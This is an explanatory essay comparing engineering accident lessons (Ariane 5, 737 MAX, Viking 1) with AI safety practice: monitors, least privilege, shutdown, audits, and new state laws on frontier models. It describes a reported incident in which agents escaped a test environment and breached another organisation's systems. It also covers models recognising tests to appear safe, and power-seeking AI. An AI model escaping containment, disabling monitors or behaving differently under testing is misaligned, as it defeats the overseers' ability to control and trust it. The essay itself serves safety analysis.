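Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the problem into two tasks. Designers must make the system behave acceptably on some set of inputs, and they and others must then restrict it to those inputs. The larger the set, the less the restriction matters. For a bank's chatbot, the set might be questions in English about a customer's own account, in conversations of up to 20 messages. Ordinary software can enforce the message limit. Checking that every question concerns the account is harder, because the software has to interpret language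 and may get it wrong.

This lesson therefore transfers only in part. A restriction on an AI model records what the developer has tested but doesn't show where the model will fail. It is more reliable when software enforces it than when users have to remember it. Even an enforced restriction cannot keep conditions constant. If the bank's customers discover that a certain phrase gets them a refund, many more of them will use it.

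### Testing the product with its users

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a study in which 57.3 percent of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3 percent assessed the full system, so most of this work is component testing.

In a hospital, each part of an AI system could pass its own tests and the system could still fail. The records software might send data to a diagnostic model in the wrong format. Doctors might misunderstand the model's suggestion or trust it too much. A language model summarising a patient's history might leave out a detail that a second model needs to estimate the patient's risk.

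The work is hard to assign because different companies control different parts. The company that trains a model cannot test every product its customers build, and the customers rarely see how it trained or tested the model. There was a similar gap between Ariane 5's supplier and its system engineers. Customers can also lose access to a model, and testing its answers does not prepare them for that. Davis and colleagues describe how Anthropic revoked Claude access without warning for Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

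This lesson transfers almost unchanged, since testers don't need to know how a model works to watch people use it. A hospital could give the finished tool to 50 doctors who have not seen the test cases and record what they decide. This is worth the trouble because, in Bean's experiment with medical advice, the models did much better alone than with people using them.

### Using one model to check another

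Some developers want one AI model to judge whether another model's proposed actions are safe. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in one task out of 1,000, and the reviewing model misses 5 percent of harmful actions. If the two models' mistakes are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 20,000 tasks. But if the reviewer is a copy of the agent, it may approve the action for the same reason the agent proposed it, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units ran the same software and failed from the same error. In the worst case, the reviewer approves every harmful action, and the rate remains one in 1,000.

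Choosing a reviewer from a different company helps, but Ron and colleagues found that coding agents from several companies had made the same mistake. Two products with different brands may also run on the same model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn of this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing it to the 2000s, when computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

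The warning about identical copies applies fully to AI, and AI developers can act on it more easily than aircraft makers. They can show the reviewer thousands of harmful actions the agent has proposed and count how many it approves. Where a mistake would be serious, they can add a different kind of check, such as a few lines of ordinary code that block any payment above $1,000 until a person approves it.

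### Limiting what an agent can do

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several limits that engineers already use elsewhere. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a set threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, for example by moving files to a holding area instead of deleting them.

A company that uses an AI agent to pay invoices could give it a separate account containing $5,000, which staff refill once a day, and have the bank reject payments to anyone not on an approved list. The agent might still misread an invoice, obey a fraudulent email or run into a programming error, but the company could not lose more than $5,000 that day. Limiting the size of each payment would not be enough, because the agent could make many payments, just as MCAS could activate repeatedly.

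Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with a contractor called Bob, whose employer pays him for his work but does not give him access to the company's bank account. If Bob is good enough at hacking, he may get in anyway, and the employer may not notice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on a similar incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment by combining several software weaknesses and broke into another organisation's systems.

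A software barrier that contained one AI model may not contain a more capable one, whereas a mechanical stop on an aircraft does not get weaker when the autopilot's software improves. Developers therefore need to try to break their own barriers again before giving a new model the same freedom as the previous one.

Requiring a person to approve every action is a poor safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the person will either start approving actions without checking them or slow the work so much that less careful competitors win. They prefer to monitor the system and involve a person only when it departs from its expected behaviour.

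This is probably the most valuable of the six lessons for agents that spend money, change files or run software, because it works even if nobody predicted the cause of the failure. It offers little protection against bad advice, because no bank or circuit breaker can measure how much a chatbot flatters its users.

### Repeating tests after every change

AI developers can test their systems more easily than aircraft manufacturers can. A test flight requires an aircraft, a crew and fuel, whereas a developer can run thousands of questions through a new version of a model overnight.

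They need this advantage because they change their systems so often. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An audit of a chatbot might name the model version, its standing instructions and the tools it can use. If the developer replaced any of these, customers would know the conclusion no longer applied until someone repeated the relevant tests.

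A small change can matter as much as a new model, as Anthropic's instruction to write briefly showed. A hospital may also need to retest a tool that its staff have not changed, because the supplier has updated the model.

The lesson transfers well if developers also add new tests. Repeating OpenAI's original tests of the GPT-4o update would not have revealed the model's flattery.

### Rehearsing a halt and a rollback

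A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than almost any physical product, but only if the means of withdrawing it still work. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, while the United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how NASA lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Engineers had designed the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could no longer reach the lander to correct the mistake.

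An AI agent that manages a company's computers could cause similar trouble by changing a password or switching off a monitoring program that staff need to stop it. Staff can check for such problems by halting the agent during normal operation, using a shutdown method it has no permission to change.

Someone also has to be willing to stop a release. Barkett and colleagues describe how engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather the night before its 1986 launch. Over the preceding years, the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to fly to those who wanted to wait. For AI, Barkett and colleagues propose that each wider stage of a release should require positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt it should not answer to the people who want to ship it. Under such a rule, the unease of GPT-4o's testers might have counted for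 more against the good user ratings.

Rollback transfers well to models that a company hosts itself. But it can't unsend an agent's emails, and a developer can't recall a model that other people have downloaded.

### Where the comparison is weaker

Carlsmith argues that engineers make bridges, planes and rockets reliable partly because they understand the physical principles that govern them. Developers of current AI models instead train a network until it performs well, then experiment to find out what it can do. An engineer with the planned trajectory could have calculated Ariane 5's horizontal bias in advance, but nobody can calculate a chatbot's answers that way.

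The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because nobody calculated the horizontal bias either. Readable software helps only if someone checks it for the right problem. Carlsmith also acknowledges that how much of older technologies' safety came from understanding rather than trial and error is an empirical question.

Investigators of AI failures often cannot be as certain of the cause as the Ariane board, which could reproduce the failure and find its cause in the code. AI researchers can rerun a model and measure how often it repeats the behaviour, as the UK institute did after the July 2026 incident, but the rate does not explain why the model behaved that way. Faults in the software around a model, such as Anthropic's server faults, are easier to trace.

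Ariane 5 also had one planned trajectory, while people use the same AI model to write poems, check contracts and run computer systems. Its developer cannot list all the conditions of use in advance. But AI developers can learn from use much faster than rocket makers, because a popular chatbot has millions of conversations a day, while a rocket may fly only a handful of times a year.

The largest difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Carlsmith notes that planes and nuclear plants never try to appear safer than they are. He cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved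 to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to behave unpredictably, so some escaped deletion.

Ofria had deleted the fast-copying programs that his test detected, so the ones it missed survived. None of them planned to deceive anyone. Developers who repeatedly correct an AI model for bad behaviour in tests could accidentally produce a similar result, and they would then trust their tests more despite having less reason to.

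Cheap testing and quick withdrawal partly compensate for these problems. Because every user of a hosted model can receive the same version, a developer can correct a fault for everyone within hours. A new fault can spread just as quickly, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers, so the advantage depends on releasing changes in stages.

### The argument that there may be no second attempt

Every precaution described so far rests on the assumption that people can study any failure that gets through and try again. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reject this assumption for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of its online supplement.

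Developers must align an AI, which means giving it aims that are safe for people, before it is capable of killing everyone, and the alignment must still hold once it is. A realistic test of whether it holds would give the AI a real opportunity to take over, and if the AI failed, nobody would survive to correct it. Developers must therefore rely on tests of weaker systems and on a theory of how the results carry over, which cannot itself be fully tested until failure would be fatal.

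Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. His friends could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

Developers might instead trick an AI into believing it could take over, then see whether it tries. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. An AI capable of actually taking over might recognize that the opportunity was fake, so the test would again cover the wrong conditions.

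Carlsmith explains how an AI might acquire the wrong aims without anyone noticing. Suppose developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead. It would then pass every test in which the arrow marks the exit, but if someone moved the arrow, it would skilfully go to the wrong place. This is another failure caused by distribution shift, but here the fault is in the system's aims. Carlsmith adds that a system that understands its situation might behave well in tests, whatever its aims, because that gets it released.

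Power is useful for many aims, so he thinks a capable agent with the wrong aims may try to gain it. He compares such a failure to the escape of an engineered virus, which, unlike the damage from a bridge collapse, spreads and becomes harder to contain.

*Irretrievability* supports the argument with engineering examples, including NASA's $813 million Mars Observer. The spacecraft disappeared in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that no test on Earth could have reproduced those conditions exactly, even though NASA's engineers understood the chemistry and physics far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

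He allows that developers can learn from small experiments beforehand, but argues that a project can contain many of them and still have only one chance to succeed. France had plenty of military experience when it built the Maginot Line, its border fortifications, but it could not rebuild them after Germany went around them in 1940. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers should stop pushing AI towards superintelligence and that governments should not let them continue.

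Carlsmith is less certain. He expects that giving a powerful AI fully safe aims will be very difficult, but thinks that narrow abilities, limited permissions and help from other AI systems might prevent disaster even if its aims are not fully safe. He also sees strong commercial reasons for caution, such as the roughly $20 billion in direct costs from the 737 MAX crashes (he misdates the crashes to 2017). He worries most about an AI that behaves well enough to be profitable but has a fault that is not yet visible.

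### The case for ordinary precautions

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with several parts of this picture. They regard AI as a powerful but normal technology that people can control with tools like those they use for other machines. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that no organisation would give an untried AI control over anything important. An AI would first have to prove itself in a series of minor roles, and one that took instructions too literally would fail early. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. The paper also treats deception as an engineering problem in which developers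 have the advantage, because they can examine a model's internals and place further safeguards around it.

They also point to market pressure. Among four self-driving car companies, those with weaker safety records generally did worse commercially, and Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit both left the business. But four companies is a very small sample, and Cruise failed after a woman had been seriously injured.

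Testing an AI in minor roles first would reveal whether it is careless or misunderstands its instructions. It is much less likely to expose an AI that behaves well only because its role is still minor. This approach also depends on each role resembling the next, and Ariane 5's flights did not resemble Ariane 4's.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* suggests that critics such as Carlsmith and the AI researcher Paul Christiano accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but think earlier experiments can teach developers a great deal about it. The disagreement is then about how much of what developers learn from weaker AI will still be true of stronger AI. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's analogies could not settle this, which seems right, because the answer depends on facts about AI models that can't be learned from a Mars probe.

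AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputing their view that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without also aligning it. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies may release, but they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

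Safety engineers offer a more practical response, which is to adapt their existing methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method common in aviation. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, then ask what would happen if each command came when it should not, failed to come, came at the wrong time or lasted too long. For MCAS, they would have asked what happens if it pushes the nose down when the nose is not too high. For an AI agent that can delete files, they would ask what happens if it deletes one that somebody still needs, and what would stop it.

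The method works on the whole system, so analysts can use it without understanding a model's internals. They still have to know which commands the system can give, which is manageable for an agent with ten permitted tools and much harder for one that can write and run any program.

### Which premises the accidents support

The accidents are good evidence for one premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that a system's success in tested conditions can be almost useless for predicting how it will behave in untested ones, even when competent engineers believe otherwise. They also show that backups and recovery procedures can fail along with the system they are meant to protect.

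The accidents give less support to the premise that a test must reproduce the real conditions. A ground test could have exposed the Ariane 5 fault by reproducing only the relevant feature of the flight. But Ariane's testers knew the planned trajectory, and their equipment could not recognise a test. Developers testing an AI system for a hidden aim may not know what conditions it will meet in use, and the system may recognise that it is being tested.

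The accidents do not help to estimate how likely an AI is to seek power or hide its intentions. MCAS had no aims, and Power Peg did not feign good behavior in tests so that it would be deployed. The July 2026 attack on a software project is more relevant because a model deliberately harmed an outsider's interests, but it did so while pursuing a task its testers had set.

The accidents also do not show that a first failure could be final. Ariane 5 flew 116 more times, and the 737 MAX is back in service. These recoveries do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which concerns a failure that leaves nobody to investigate. Accepting or rejecting their conclusion requires evidence about AI.

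### Audits and release practices in late 2026

Developers already release many changes in stages, but they mostly decide for themselves which results are good enough to continue. Barkett and colleagues want enforceable criteria for going back. They warn that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, though they admit that the public evidence about AI companies fits healthy learning as well as drift.

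Outside audits remain limited. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Most outside assessors now work from public information, and when a company gives them more access, it can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what they publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, but the company's influence over its assessors is a problem regardless.

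Audits of how the parts of an AI system work together are even less developed. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, found 58 that focused on this, and reported that nearly two-thirds of those proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. Their search ended in November 2024, so it missed any later progress. One study set out to audit skin cancer recognition systems but measured only the model's performance. In aerospace, auditors must be independent, follow a traceable process and test the whole system for system-level faults.

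### The new state laws

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) traces their shared template to California's SB 53. The laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Every three months, the largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as Wiley explains. Internal use matters because a model can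 cause harm before its release, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The New York law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes an exception for deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible, since developers who had to report every successful test might run fewer. But developers must decide which behaviour a test was designed to provoke, and the July 2026 attack occurred in a test designed to measure something else.

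Illinois's law goes furthest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it was signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and will require annual audits by an independent third party from 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of that size.

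The Illinois audits will examine compliance. If auditors check only whether a company ran the tests it promised, without asking which conditions those tests left out, they could repeat the mistake of Knight Capital's compliance staff.

Illinois also requires a report before a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Changing a chatbot's standing instructions or how its requests are routed would probably not count as a substantial modification. The incident rules focus on catastrophic risk, so they probably would not have covered the GPT-4o update or Anthropic's server faults.

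The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, according to Davis and colleagues. They found that it focuses on general-purpose models and that only two of its obligations apply directly to systems built from them: providers must mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form and cooperate with the authorities. The Act also leaves unclear how much a company can modify someone else's model before taking on a developer's legal duties.
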